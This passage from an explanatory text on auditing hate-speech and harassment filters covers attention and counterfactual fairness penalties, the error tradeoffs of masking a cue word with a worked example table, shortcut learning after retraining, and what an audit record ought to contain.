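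This is a reason to be cautious about *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), which reports that training of this kind raised the precision of attention on identity terms from 0.27 to 0.94. The figure measures where attention goes, not how many harmless posts the classifier flags. Kennedy and colleagues' penalty is harder to satisfy without changing the classifier's behaviour, because they calculate φ by masking the word and running the whole network.

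Another option is to penalise the classifier for giving different scores to copies of a text that name different groups. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving counterfactual generation for fair hate speech detection*, apply this penalty only where a language model rates the copies about equally plausible, because some stereotypes apply to one group and make little sense for another. They report better results on fairness measures with no loss in detecting hate speech.

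### When the word is also evidence

Reducing the influence of "football" should do little harm to a filter's performance, but "disgusting" is real evidence of abuse, so weakening it can let harassing posts through. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 posts contain "disgusting", and 300 of those are harassment while 700 are harmless. The table compares an imaginary filter before repair with two repaired versions.

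| Filter | Harassing posts missed | Harmless posts blocked | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before repair | 20 of 300 (7%) | 350 of 700 (50%) | 370 |
| Word masked | 105 of 300 (35%) | 70 of 700 (10%) | 175 |
| Retrained with both kinds of difficult example | 45 of 300 (15%) | 84 of 700 (12%) | 129 |

Masking more than halves the number of errors but lets through five times as many harassing posts. It correctly allows 280 more harmless posts and misses 85 more harassing ones, which is worthwhile only if missing a harassing post is less than about 3.3 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. A service for children might well reject that tradeoff. Retraining with difficult examples of both classes correctly allows 266 more harmless posts and misses 25 more harassing ones. This is a much better tradeoff, but someone has to write and check the examples.

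Platform-wide error rates can hide the damage. Suppose there are 2,700 other harassing posts, and the filter misses 540 of them both before and after masking. The overall miss rate rises only from 18.7% to 21.5%, even though it quintuples among posts with the word. Retraining may also shift all the scores, so the operator should choose the threshold again before comparing the filters.

### Auditing the retrained filter

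A strong cue can keep a network from learning a weaker one, so a filter retrained with "football" masked may start to rely on "announcer" instead. If nine in ten of the harassing football posts also mention an announcer or a commentator, the new filter can make nearly the same mistakes as the old one.

After Kennedy and colleagues applied their penalty, "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places in their word rankings and "jews" by 773. The words that entered the top 20 included "poisoned" and "infection", which the researchers reasonably connect with dehumanising language. But "stayed" also rose by 5,606 places and "alive" by 1,013, and neither is an obvious sign of hate. They may be rare words with unreliable averages or new shortcuts, and an editing test is the only way to find out which.

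The second audit should use the same texts and weighting as the first so the rankings are comparable. If the repair penalised one kind of attribution, the auditor should also use a different kind. Retraining the original filter without any repair also helps, because a new random start alone will move some words up or down the ranking. The auditor then repeats the editing tests on the repaired word and any word that has risen sharply. After several rounds of repair, the operator will have adapted the filter to the audit texts, so the final error rates should come from texts not used to choose the repairs.

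Repeated audits are only comparable if the reviewer keeps a record of each one. It should contain:

- the version of the filter, its threshold, and the source, date and number of texts in each class, with a note of how the reviewer handled duplicates
- the attribution method, its baseline and the class score it explained, along with the weighting formula and the minimum word count
- every suspected word or group of words, including those the reviewer cleared, and the part of the policy that justified clearing them
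- the edits and control edits for each suspect, the number of texts tested and the average change in score
- false-positive and false-negative rates before and after the repair, listed separately for texts with and without the word, for each source, and for each group of people that the texts mention

The reviewer should write down the counts as well as the percentages. If a group has only 50 harmless texts, a fall in its false-positive rate from 10% to 4% means three fewer blocked texts, which could easily be due to chance.
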